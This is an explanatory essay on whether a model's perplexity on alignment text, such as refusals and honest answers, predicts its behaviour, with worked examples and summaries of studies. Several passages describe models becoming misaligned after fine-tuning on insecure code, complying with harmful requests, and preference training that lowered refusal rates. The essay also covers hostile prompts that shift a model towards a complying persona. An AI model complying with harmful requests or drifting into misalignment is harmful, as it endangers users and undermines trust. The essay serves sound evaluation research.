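# Perplexity on alignment text as a measure of how a language model will behave

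## What the measure is and why researchers use it

A language model is a program that reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Perplexity measures how well the model predicts a particular text. It is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. In lecture slides, Hashimoto (2024) calls perplexity the standard evaluation metric for language models.

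AI safety researchers change a model's training data in the hope of making the model behave better, and they need a way to tell whether the change worked. One candidate that takes little compute is the model's perplexity on alignment text, meaning how well the model predicts text that shows an AI behaving well. Such text might be a refusal of a harmful request, an honest answer or a story about a trustworthy machine.

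### From one refusal to a number

Suppose a user asks how to get past the lock on a neighbour's door, and the reply in the text is "I can't help with that." The model reads the question, then assigns a probability to each token of the reply in turn. The figures below are invented, with "can't" counted as a single token.

| Token of the reply | Probability, given everything before it | Loss in nats |
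| --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| can't | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| help | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| with | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| that | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| . | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, and its unit is the nat. It is zero for a token the model was certain of and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. For a reply of T tokens y₁ … y_T after a prompt x, the loss on the whole reply is the average:

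L = −(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

Perplexity is exp(L). Here the total is 2.04 nats, the average L is 0.34 nats per token, and the perplexity is about 1.4. A perplexity of 8 means the model did as well on average as someone guessing evenly among eight tokens at every step.

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.13, so a model sampling from them would open with exactly this sentence about 13% of the time. It might also refuse in many other wordings, so its overall refusal rate could be 20% or 95%.

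Two papers can also report different numbers for the same model and text, because researchers choose which tokens to count and how to average the loss. Most count only the reply, not the prompt. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) uses loss on held-out human responses as its main measure of how closely a model resembles people. It adds up the loss within each response and then averages over responses, which gives a long response more weight than a per-token average would.

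### Scoring a text and generating one

The values in the table come from scoring a text that the researcher supplies. The model gives each token a probability based on the earlier tokens in that text, even if it would have written something different. For example, 0.80 is the probability of "help" after "I can't", and it stays 0.80 even if the model would hardly ever have written "can't".

When generating text, by contrast, the model draws a token from its distribution, adds it to the context, and predicts the next one from the prompt and its own output so far (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). If the first draw is "Sure", the model continues a reply that begins with "Sure", and the high probabilities further down the table don't affect what it writes.

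A model's behavior also depends on the settings used to generate text, such as temperature. Lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution from which the model draws each token. In an example from *Large Language Models*, a draft chapter of the same textbook, the most likely token's probability rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. Researchers normally compute the loss from the unsharpened probabilities, so changing the temperature can change how often a model refuses without changing its loss on a text.

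Models are trained by scoring existing text (teacher forcing) but then have to generate their own, and researchers have argued for years about how much harm this mismatch does. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, gave models real text to continue instead of their own output. They found that the mismatch reduced quality somewhat, but the loss was limited and did not seem to build up over the passage. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022), by contrast, gives a formal account of how errors compound and evidence that they do. This dispute is about the general quality of generated text. The worry for refusals is more specific, because a single early token can determine whether the model refuses or complies.

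### Stages of training, and what counts as behaviour

The stage of training at which researchers take the measurement also matters. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. That training happens in post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as fine-tuning on instructions and responses, training on human preferences between two replies, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Many developers also add a stage called midtraining near the end of pretraining, which uses a smaller and more carefully selected mix of data.

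Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters through every stage: 500 billion tokens of web text, 50 billion tokens of midtraining, 2.15 million training conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. In two of their four models, about 1% of the tokens before post-training came from synthetic documents about how AI systems act. The share of training tokens that comes from one kind of data is called a mixture proportion. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing time on H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, so few groups have enough compute to test ten proportions at that scale and see which works best.

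Researchers score the model on held-out text, which they have kept out of training, because a model can reach a very low loss on a passage simply from having seen it before.

Researchers hope to learn about a model's disposition, which is its tendency to act in a certain way across a stated range of situations, expressed as a probability. If a model refuses 83 of 100 requests for help with burglary, its estimated disposition to refuse such requests is 0.83. That estimate does not cover requests for malware. Tice and colleagues describe a closely related idea, which they call the alignment prior. It is the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when a prompt asks it to act as a particular persona. A persona is a consistent speaker or character that the model can imitate.

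### Three kinds of alignment text

Refusal dialogues like the one about the lock are closest to behaviour, because the assistant might itself write the scored text. Researchers hope that a model which gives high probability to refusals after harmful requests will refuse when it gets such a request. But refusals are so alike that a drop in loss on them may reflect little more than a stock phrase. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes the typical refusal as a fixed apology followed by a statement of inability. In its fine-tuning experiments, models took roughly 100 training steps to reproduce a fixed refusal almost perfectly, even on harmful prompts kept out of training, and they learned a fixed reply unrelated to the request just as fast.

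Another kind of alignment text consists of honest answers. In one example, a user writes that a friend's fund guarantees four per cent a month and asks whether to put their savings in. The text continues: "No. Nobody can guarantee a return like that, and the promise itself is a common sign of fraud." A low loss on such text is supposed to indicate that the model will tell the truth even when the user would prefer a different answer.

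The third kind of alignment text describes AI systems from the outside, in fiction, news or research prose, and the model is not a speaker in it. A passage might read: "The scheduling system found that the new script would have switched off its own monitoring. It stopped the job and wrote to the engineer on duty." Researchers hope a model that predicts such passages well has learned a general pattern of how AI systems act, and that it will follow this pattern when a prompt tells it that it is an AI system. This requires going from predicting a character to acting as that character, a step that neither of the other kinds requires in quite the same form.

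### Why the measure appeals

The first reason researchers use the measure is that it takes less work than generating and judging responses. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a small chat model on three sets of harmful advice and tested how far the harm had spread to other topics. For the generation test, they drew 1,344 responses of up to 600 tokens from each model and had another language model judge them. Their likelihood measure needed only 60 prompts, each with one good and one bad reply already written, and no judge. But they state that it "does not directly estimate generated misalignment", so they ran the generation test as well.

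Loss also varies smoothly, whereas a count of good and bad answers changes in jumps or stops changing. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, tested two base models on 50 pairs of answers about animal welfare, and before any fine-tuning both models already preferred the pro-welfare answer in 48 of them. That left the count almost no room to rise, but the average gap in log-probability could still change. On the smaller model, the gap differed by 0.17 nats per token between training on passages with explicit moral vocabulary and training on matched passages without it. They chose base models partly because scoring doesn't require the model to follow instructions or compose a reply. This is much of the measure's appeal to people who work on training data, because they can use it on a one-billion-parameter model that could not hold a conversation.

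Judges have faults too. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found that his judge scored alignment from 0 to 100 but used only about ten distinct values, so the share of answers below the cut-off mostly reflected how often the judge gave one particular score. He preferred a log-probability margin, which he could also differentiate to trace the effect of a single training step.

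His results also show the risk. A first training step on insecure code moved the margin further towards misaligned answers than a first step on the same code presented as teaching material. But when the fine-tuned models each wrote 400 free-form answers, the judge marked 1.8 to 5.2% as misaligned after the insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after the teaching version, so the order was, if anything, reversed. Perhaps the margin picked up a real difference that was too small for the judge to detect, or perhaps the difference never affects what the model writes.

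All three papers compare a good reply with a bad one. This comparison removes some of the unrelated factors that affect the loss when it is measured on good text alone.

### Two things called perplexity

The measure is a model's perplexity on a fixed reference text, which is the same for every model being compared. Papers also report perplexity on text that a model generated itself, but this measures something different. *ThinkSafe* (2026) scored safety training examples under the model that was about to be trained on them. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, perplexity was 1.55 on examples it had generated itself and 7.35 on a rival dataset distilled from an outside teacher model. These figures show how familiar the examples were to the model. They are not evidence that it behaves well, because a model that complied with every harmful request in the same few words would also have very low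 perplexity on its own output.

The two can be hard to tell apart when the reference text comes from one of the models being compared. Every reply that Haseeb and Tahir scored, good or bad, came from their medical-advice model, and they note that this may bias the measurement.

### From sorting documents to judging models

An early study, *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021), used likelihood to filter hateful material from 366 gigabytes of web text rather than to judge a model's behaviour. The researchers wrote short statements typical of the rhetoric they wanted to exclude, appended each to the opening of every document, and had a model with 1.5 billion parameters compute how likely the statement was as a continuation. A high likelihood suggested that the document expressed similar views. Human reviewers found harmful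 content in 9.43% of the documents marked for removal and 0.66% of the rest. The method helped find harmful text, but it was imprecise, since 83% of the marked documents were harmless.

To test whether the filtering had worked, the researchers trained models with 355 million parameters and used an automatic classifier to score 5,000 generated samples from each for toxicity. Maximum toxicity was 0.93 for the model trained on unfiltered text, 0.88 after a simple word blocklist, and 0.78 after the blocklist and the likelihood filter together. Perplexity on lm1b, a standard benchmark of general prose, ranked the models differently. The unfiltered model was the most toxic but predicted the benchmark text best, with a perplexity of 41.3, compared with 43.5 for the model with both filters and 46.7 for the model with only the blocklist.

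A separate comparison of two 128-million-parameter models showed the same pattern, with a perplexity of 80.4 after blocklist filtering and 73.1 without it. Ngo and colleagues suspected that the benchmark, lm1b, caused the gap, because 2.3% of its examples contained words from the blocklist. But when they removed those examples, the filtered model was still about 10% worse. These results rule out general perplexity as a stand-in for how a model behaves, but they aren't direct evidence against using alignment text, since lm1b was never meant to show good behaviour.

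More recently, some researchers have treated perplexity on chosen text as evidence about a model's values. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on 118 passages about animal welfare that volunteers had added to Wikipedia. The fine-tuned model's perplexity on animal-welfare text was 8.4, compared with 11.9 for the original model and 12.4 for one trained on unrelated passages. The paper's subtitle is about how such edits shape "LLM values". The abstract describes the test text as held-out, but the methods section doesn't mention holding any text out. The researchers also caution that they measured prediction, not what a chatbot says in conversation.

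Brazilek's follow-up with Dunn gives a stronger reason for doubt. They also started with perplexity, and two features of the training passages, moral vocabulary and hedging, seemed to have strong effects. When they rewrote the passages so that both versions in each pair used nearly the same animal-welfare words, the effects almost disappeared, because the model had been learning the vocabulary of animal welfare rather than a position on it.

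The measure takes little compute, is fine-grained and is available early, but at least one team that used it carefully has already drawn a wrong conclusion from it. Researchers would like to rely on it to compare models, especially when choosing between data mixtures, by assuming that if two models are scored on the same held-out alignment text, the one with the lower loss will behave better.

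## How much a loss can say about behaviour

That assumption is partly true. A model that gave every reply the same probability as the source of the alignment text does would behave exactly like that source, and a model whose probabilities were very close would behave almost the same way. Refusals are the simplest case for working out how close the probabilities need to be, because to a first approximation a reply is either a refusal or it isn't.

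### Entropy and excess loss

Suppose some source, perhaps a team of writers or another language model, replies to harmful requests. For a prompt x, let P(y|x) be the probability that the source gives the reply y, and M(y|x) the probability that the model gives it. The model's total loss on a reply is −log M(y|x), added up over the tokens rather than averaged. Its expected value over the source's replies is

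E[−log M(y|x)] = H(P) + KL(P‖M)

H(P) is the entropy of the source, the expected value of −log P(y|x). It measures how unpredictable the source's replies are, and no model can have an expected loss below it. KL(P‖M) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected value of log P(y|x) − log M(y|x). This is the excess loss, which arises because the model's probabilities differ from the source's. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the probabilities match exactly. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses the same formula for language models, with "cross-entropy" as the name for the expected loss.

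For example, suppose the source always refuses and uses four wordings equally often. Its entropy is log 4, or 1.39 nats. A model that refuses 90% of the time, using the same four wordings equally often, gives each a probability of 0.225. Its total loss is 1.49 nats, so its excess loss is 0.105 nats.

### From excess loss to a refusal rate

Let w be the probability that the model refuses a given prompt, in any wording. The probability of one particular refusal is then w times the probability that the model chooses that wording when it refuses. If the source always refuses, putting this product into the definition of the excess loss gives

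KL(P‖M) = −log w + KL(P‖M_refusal)

where M_refusal is the distribution of the model's wordings when it does refuse. The term −log w is a refusal cost, which the model pays for giving only part of its probability to refusing. The remaining term is a wording cost, which it pays for phrasing its refusals differently from the source. Since the wording cost can't be negative, the refusal cost can't exceed the total excess loss. Writing ε for that total,

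w ≥ e^(−ε)

For a test set of many prompts with an average excess of ε, the average refusal rate is still at least e^(−ε). This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a set of probabilities is never lower than the exponential of their average logarithm. For a 200-token reply, the guarantee is as follows.

| Total excess loss (nats) | Guaranteed refusal rate | Excess per token over 200 tokens |
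| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.00005 |
| 0.105 | 90% | 0.0005 |
| 0.69 | 50% | 0.0035 |
| 2.3 | 10% | 0.012 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 0.023 |

This is the strongest guarantee ε alone can give, because a model that words its refusals exactly like the source refuses at a rate of exactly e^(−ε).

The guarantee is weaker if some of the reference replies comply. If the source refuses with probability r and the model with probability w, the excess loss is at least r log(r/w) + (1−r) log((1−r)/(1−w)). Suppose one reference reply in ten complies, so r is 0.9. With an excess loss of 0.105 nats, the model's refusal rate could then be as low as 71%, so a few badly labelled examples matter.

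Research on imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert, connects loss and behaviour in a similar way. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) converts a guarantee about log loss into one about how well the trained system performs when it acts on its own. It notes that autoregressive language modelling is based on the same kind of training, so a sufficiently low excess loss does constrain a language model's behaviour. The guarantee is hard to use because it depends on the total excess loss over the whole reply, and researchers usually know neither the total loss nor how much of it is excess.

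### Why the loss does not reveal the excess

In the example with four wordings, a model that refuses 90% of the time had a total loss of 1.49 nats. If the source had always used one fixed sentence, its entropy would be zero, and the same loss would mean the model gave that sentence a probability of 22.5%. The loss alone does not distinguish these cases.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make the general point that researchers can't estimate the KL divergence from text alone, because it depends on the source's unknown probabilities. They can estimate the expected loss, which is an upper bound on the divergence because entropy is never negative. Even when the entropy is unknown, the loss guarantees that the model refuses with probability at least e to the minus total loss. For the six-token refusal about the neighbour's lock, this minimum is 13%, the probability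 of producing that exact sentence. For a 200-token refusal with the same average loss of 0.34 nats per token, the total loss is 68 nats and the minimum is about 3 in 10³⁰.

It is hard to estimate the entropy separately and subtract it, because the usual estimates of the entropy of text come from language models' own losses, which are upper bounds too, as *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) explains. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how the loss of four models changes as they see more of the preceding text. On a large collection of web pages, the loss kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off. The loss on poetry was higher and seemed to level off, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because of the writing itself or how much similar text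 the models had trained on.

Refusals are more repetitive than web pages, so their entropy is presumably lower and perhaps easier to estimate. But guaranteeing a 90% refusal rate on 200-token replies would require knowing that entropy to within about 0.0005 nats per token.

One exception matters for alignment text because much of it is synthetic. Chen and colleagues note that the source's probabilities are available when the source is a teacher model whose log-probabilities the researcher can read. A researcher who generates the reference refusals with such a model could record the teacher's loss on each one and subtract it from the loss of the model being tested. This works only if the recorded probabilities describe the final text, which they don't if the replies were sampled at a temperature the probabilities don't reflect, or were later filtered or rewritten.

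### Comparing two models

Researchers usually want to know which of two models is better, and they don't need the entropy for that. If both models are scored on the same text, the entropy is the same for both, so the model with the lower expected loss also has the lower excess loss and the better guarantee. But it may not have the higher refusal rate, because excess loss includes errors in predicting the wording as well as errors in predicting whether to refuse.

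Suppose model A refuses 5% of the time and its wording adds 10 nats to its loss, while model B refuses 95% of the time and its wording adds 30 nats. Over 200 tokens, A's excess loss is 0.065 nats per token and B's is 0.150. A researcher who picked the model with the lower loss would choose A, which complies 95% of the time. The minimum refusal rates that these losses guarantee are far too low to reveal the problem, since even A's is only about 2 in a million.

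Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, prove a more general result of this kind about total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Refusing is one such event, so a model at a small distance from the source must refuse almost as often as the source does. They show that loss can rank two models in the wrong order by this distance, even when one is substantially closer to the source. They also show that the ranking is reliable if at least one of the models gives every reply nearly the same probability as the source does. A model that had copied its teacher very closely could meet this condition, but a base model scored on refusals it did not write is unlikely to.

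### A model that refuses one time in a hundred

The part of the loss that depends on how often a model refuses can also be too small to notice, even if the wording is perfect. If a model refuses with probability w and words its refusals exactly like the 200-token references, the wording adds no excess loss, so the total excess is −log w. At w = 1% this is 4.61 nats, or 0.0230 per token. At w = 90% it is 0.105 nats, or 0.0005 per token. Going from a model that almost always complies to one that usually refuses therefore lowers the average loss by about 0.0225 nats per token, which would reduce a perplexity of 3.00 to 2.93.

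With enough test text, a researcher could measure a change of 0.0225 quite accurately, but it would be harder to tell what caused it, because learning the text's style or vocabulary can change the loss by much more. In the animal-welfare experiment by Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, fine-tuning lowered the loss by 0.35 nats per token, about fifteen times as much, and vocabulary may explain much of that drop. If a new data mixture greatly raised the model's refusal rate but also made it slightly worse at predicting the references' phrasing, the two effects on the loss could cancel out.

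A model can have a low loss and still generate mostly worthless output. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) made this argument about image models in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, crediting earlier work by van den Oord and Dambre. Suppose a combined model draws each image from an excellent model 1% of the time and from white noise the other 99%. Almost everything it generates is worthless. But it gives every real image at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model does, so its total loss per image is higher by at most log 100, or 4.61 nats. That limit doesn't depend on the size of the image, whereas the total losses of different models could differ by thousands of nats even for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

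Conversely, replacing the noise with a model that reproduces its training images makes 99% of the samples look real, and the loss again rises by no more than 4.61 nats. Theis and colleagues concluded that the loss is largely independent of how the samples look.

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) describe a similar problem with text in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*. Perplexity penalises a model that fails to cover the variety of human writing, but doesn't sufficiently penalise one that occasionally produces bad output. They found that human judges have the opposite weakness, since judges can't tell when a model is simply copying its training data. They therefore combined the two kinds of evaluation.

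Refusals are an easier case than images in one respect, because they are much shorter. The 4.5 nats between a 1% and a 90% refusal rate come to 0.75 nats per token over a six-token refusal, which would stand out, but over 200 tokens they are hard to tell apart from a change of style. So researchers who use this measure have good reason to prefer short references, or at least to report total loss as well as the per-token average.

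A low loss is better evidence that a model can refuse than that it usually will. If someone draws 300 replies from a model that refuses 1% of the time and keeps the best, the chance of having at least one refusal to choose from is about 95%. Chen and colleagues prove that this best-of-many sampling succeeds if and only if the model has good coverage, meaning that it rarely gives a reply from the source a probability many times smaller than the source does. They also link coverage to post-training by reinforcement learning, which has to start from good replies that the model already produces now and then. So a base model with a low loss on refusals might be easy to train to refuse, even if it complies with nearly everything at first. But loss is an imperfect measure of coverage too. When Chen and colleagues trained small models on a graph-reasoning task, the loss kept improving during training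 while coverage sometimes got worse.

### Why most of a refusal is easy to predict

A model that almost never refuses can still predict a 200-token refusal well, because the researcher supplies the text of the refusal. The first few words show what kind of speaker is talking, and the model uses them to predict the rest.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a formula that describes this. They treat a model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋, with weight α, and a well-behaved component P₊, with weight 1−α. The components could correspond to different kinds of source in the training data. These weights hold before the model has read anything. After it has read some text s, the odds in favour of the well-behaved component are

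(1−α)/α × P₊(s)/P₋(s)

Text that is much more likely to come from one component increases that component's weight. Wolf and colleagues focused on hostile prompts, which can increase the weight of an ill-behaved component that normally has very little. The opening of a refusal in a test set reduces that component's weight.

The next example mixes a persona that refuses with one that complies, and the refusing persona starts with a weight of 1%. The probabilities are invented. The last column shows how much the mixture's loss on each token exceeds the refusing persona's.

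| Token | Probability from the refusing persona | Probability from the complying persona | Weight of the refusing persona before the token | Extra loss (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 2.22 |
| can't | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.092 | 2.38 |
| help | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.988 | 0.01 |

"I" is a more common opening for the refusing persona, so its weight rises from 1% to 9%. "Can't" is very rare from the complying persona, so it raises that weight to nearly 100%. Refusing so rarely can add at most 4.61 nats to the model's loss, and these two tokens account for 4.59 of them. The other 198 tokens add only about 0.01 in total, because by then the model predicts the text almost as well as one that always refuses. The loss on those 198 tokens depends on how well the model has learned to phrase a refusal, and it gives almost no information about whether the model would have started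 one.

Theis and colleagues did the same calculation for their mixture of good images and noise. When the combined model fills in missing pixels, the visible pixels shift nearly all the weight to the good component, so the model does well even though 99% of the images it generates from scratch are noise.

Wolf and colleagues describe the mixture as one of several ways to model personas. They could not extract its components from a real model, so in their experiments they used versions of the model that they had fine-tuned to show a particular behaviour. The arithmetic about refusals doesn't depend on how personas are modelled, because anyone can sort a model's possible replies into refusals and everything else, and the model's distribution is by definition a mixture of the two. But the arithmetic doesn't show whether a real model has a consistent refusing persona that carries over from one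 prompt to another.

If most of the evidence is in the first few tokens, where the model starts to refuse or comply, researchers can also score those tokens alone.

Averaging can hide other kinds of error too. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studies models that have to copy out a string of 0s and 1s. It proves that if a common type of Transformer (the standard design for language models) copies some arbitrarily long string confidently and correctly, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly with an average loss almost as low. The experiments compared a long row of 0s with the same row ending in a 1. As the rows got longer, the average losses moved closer together, while the probability of copying the final 1 correctly fell sharply. Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose model from Google, showed the same trend with more noise. Averaging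 can hide a single wrong decision at the start of a long reply in the same way.

Some behaviours, such as honesty, depend on the whole answer rather than a few tokens, and a small excess loss on each token can build up as the model continues from its own output. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) analysed how a small average error can become a large one over long generations. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that human text stays about equally predictable throughout, whereas model-generated text becomes less predictable as it gets longer. On two of the datasets, this happened about as quickly in larger models as in smaller ones. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding* gives a worst-case bound on the mismatch between generated and human text. The bound grows faster than the length of the text, and the paper concludes that even a small cross-entropy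 may give little control over what a model generates.

### Limits of the guarantee

Even when a researcher knows the excess loss, the guarantee covers only prompts like those in the test set. A model with a very low excess on requests about burglary could still help with malware, or with burglary when the request is disguised as fiction. The formula from Wolf and colleagues shows how a new prompt can cause this, by shifting the weight towards the complying component before the reply begins. Even within the test set, the guarantee applies only to the average. An average excess of 0.105 nats is compatible with a model that always refuses in the source's own words on 98% of the prompts and refuses the other 2% only one time in a hundred.

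The guarantee also assumes that replies are sampled from the probabilities the researcher scored. Many evaluations use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Suppose one token determines whether the model refuses or complies, and the probability of refusing there rises from 49% to 51%. The total loss on a refusal falls by only 0.04 nats, or 0.0002 per token over 200 tokens, but under greedy decoding the model goes from never refusing to always refusing. If the probability instead rises from 1% to 45%, the total loss falls by 3.8 nats, but the model still always complies because complying remains more likely.

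Low temperatures have the same effect, but milder. In Veličković and colleagues' formula for a choice between two tokens, a temperature of θ changes a probability p to p^(1/θ) / (p^(1/θ) + (1−p)^(1/θ)). At a temperature of 0.1, a 40% chance of refusing becomes 1.7%, and a 60% chance becomes 98.3%.

Even a strong guarantee can fail under greedy decoding. Suppose the source always refuses, using ten different openings equally often. The model uses each of these openings 9% of the time, and the other 10% of the time it starts with "Sure" and complies. Its excess loss is 0.105 nats, and under normal sampling it refuses 90% of the time, as guaranteed. But "Sure" is the most likely first token, so under greedy decoding the model always complies.

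Loss on refusals also doesn't measure what the model does when it doesn't refuse. Aiyer and colleagues point out that if a model gives probability to outputs the source never produces, the score doesn't show which of those outputs received it, because none of them appear in the test data. Two models that each refuse 90% of the time could have identical losses even if, in the remaining 10% of cases, one asks what the user is trying to do and the other writes working instructions for a weapon.

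In the same paper, Aiyer and colleagues prove that no method can reliably rank models by KL divergence from a finite amount of text, even roughly, because replies too rare to appear in the sample can determine the true value. Counting how often a behaviour occurs is much more reliable. For example, each reply either refuses or doesn't, so by a standard bound about 740 sampled replies are enough to estimate a refusal rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however long or varied the replies are. But someone still has to generate and judge those replies, and using the loss was supposed to avoid that work.

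Finally, a high loss doesn't show that a model behaves badly. If a model refuses every harmful request with "No, I won't do that", none of its excess loss comes from failing to refuse. But it may give very little probability to a 200-token reference that apologises, explains the danger and suggests a helpline. If the difference in wording adds half a nat per token, the model's excess loss is 100 nats and its guaranteed refusal rate is practically zero, although its actual refusal rate is 100%. Differences in wording can add any amount of loss, so training a model to refuse more often, but in its own words, can raise its loss on the reference text. Researchers have measured cases in which loss rose while behaviour improved.

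## When behaviour improves while loss gets worse

Developers of chat models noticed this early because during fine-tuning they track both the loss on held-out examples and ratings of the model's outputs. The best-known cases date from 2022 to 2024.

### Training past the lowest loss

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with replies written by contractors, for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. After one epoch, the loss on held-out replies began to rise, the usual sign of overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and predicts new ones worse. But further epochs kept raising both the human ratings and the score from a reward model, which is trained to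 predict which replies people prefer. The researchers therefore chose their final version by reward-model score, and noted that Wu and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2021.

The conditions in this experiment were favourable for using loss as a measure of behaviour. The held-out replies came from the same contractors and kinds of prompt as the training data, so they were examples of what the model was supposed to produce.

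In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, 400 of them from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. During training, they measured perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples and had ChatGPT grade the model's own responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Both perplexity and the grades rose as training went on. The team saw similar trends in models with 7 and 30 billion parameters and with other mixtures of fine-tuning data. Because they could not use perplexity to decide when to stop, they picked a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 development prompts. In a later comparison, human judges rated the chosen model's responses as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

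Zhou and colleagues told ChatGPT to give the top grade only to responses that used headings, bullet points or numbered lists, so part of the rise in grades could come from the model learning to format its responses that way. But they had already noticed the pattern when reading the responses themselves, and used ChatGPT to measure it.

Overconfidence probably explains much of the divergence. Suppose that at some point in a reply, good writers choose a clear phrasing 80% of the time and a clumsy one 20% of the time, and a model has learned these probabilities. Its expected loss there is 0.50 nats. If further training makes the model more confident, shifting the probabilities to 94% and 6%, its expected loss rises to 0.61 nats. This happens because the held-out text still contains the clumsy phrasing 20% of the time, and the loss on each of those cases has risen from 1.6 nats to 2.8. But a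 judge who reads the model's output sees the clear phrasing more often than before.

### Preference training and the falling probability of good replies

In these experiments the model was at least learning to predict good replies. Much of post-training has a different objective. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻. Training minimises

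−log σ( β [ log p(y⁺|x)/p(y⁻|x) − log p_ref(y⁺|x)/p_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

Here p is the model being trained, p_ref is a fixed reference model, usually a copy of p from before DPO began, and β is a constant the developer sets. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The bracket contains the model's margin between the two replies, in nats, minus the reference model's margin. The objective falls whenever that difference grows.

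The DPO objective doesn't depend on the probability of the preferred reply by itself. Suppose the model starts with a log-probability of −20 for the preferred reply and −22 for the rejected one, and after training these are −25 and −40, so the margin has grown from 2 nats to 15. With β at 0.1, the DPO objective has fallen from 0.69 to 0.24, so training went well by that measure. But the total loss on the preferred reply has risen by 5 nats, and the model is now about 150 times less likely to produce it.

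This happens often in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, cite half a dozen papers that report it and call it likelihood displacement. Because probabilities add up to one, any probability the preferred reply loses must go to other replies. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those replies are about as good, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

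To see where the probability goes, they gave the model prompts that each contained a statement, and it answered with one token whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned small open models to give the preferred answer, then applied DPO to one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this with ten prompts. The table gives the average probability of the preferred answer before DPO and at its lowest point during training. The losses are the negative logs of those averages.

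| Model | Preferred and rejected answers | Probability of the preferred answer | Loss on it (nats) | Notable answers that gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.04 → 1.31 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.01 → 3.51 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.02 → 0.94 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
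| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 4.61 | Another form of "no", but also "Yes" |

Llama-3-8B's loss on the answer "Yes" rose by 3.5 nats, although the model had only shifted to writing "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. OLMo-1B's loss on "No" rose slightly more, but that model had shifted towards the opposite answer. The size of a rise in loss on good text therefore doesn't show whether a model's answer has changed or only the way it writes that answer.

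The swing in OLMo-1B was also brief. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and its increase was among the three largest in every run the researchers kept. By step 25, forms of "no" had nearly all the probability.

Razin and colleagues explain the swing by how a model represents tokens. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers, and tokens with related meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. DPO pushes the model's internal state along the difference between the vectors for the preferred and rejected answers. When those answers are "No" and "Never", much of what they have in common cancels out, and what is left can point towards tokens that are unrelated to refusing or that mean the opposite. The more alike the two answers are, the more the push against the rejected one also lowers the probability of the preferred one.

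### When the lost probability goes to harmful replies

The same thing can happen with whole refusals. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of requests for testing refusals, the model wrote two replies. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or not, and the researchers preferred refusals, using a reward model to break ties. The models already refused most unsafe requests, so both replies were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs.

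Training on these pairs made the models much less safe. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Training made one refusal more likely relative to the other, but both lost probability to replies that complied.

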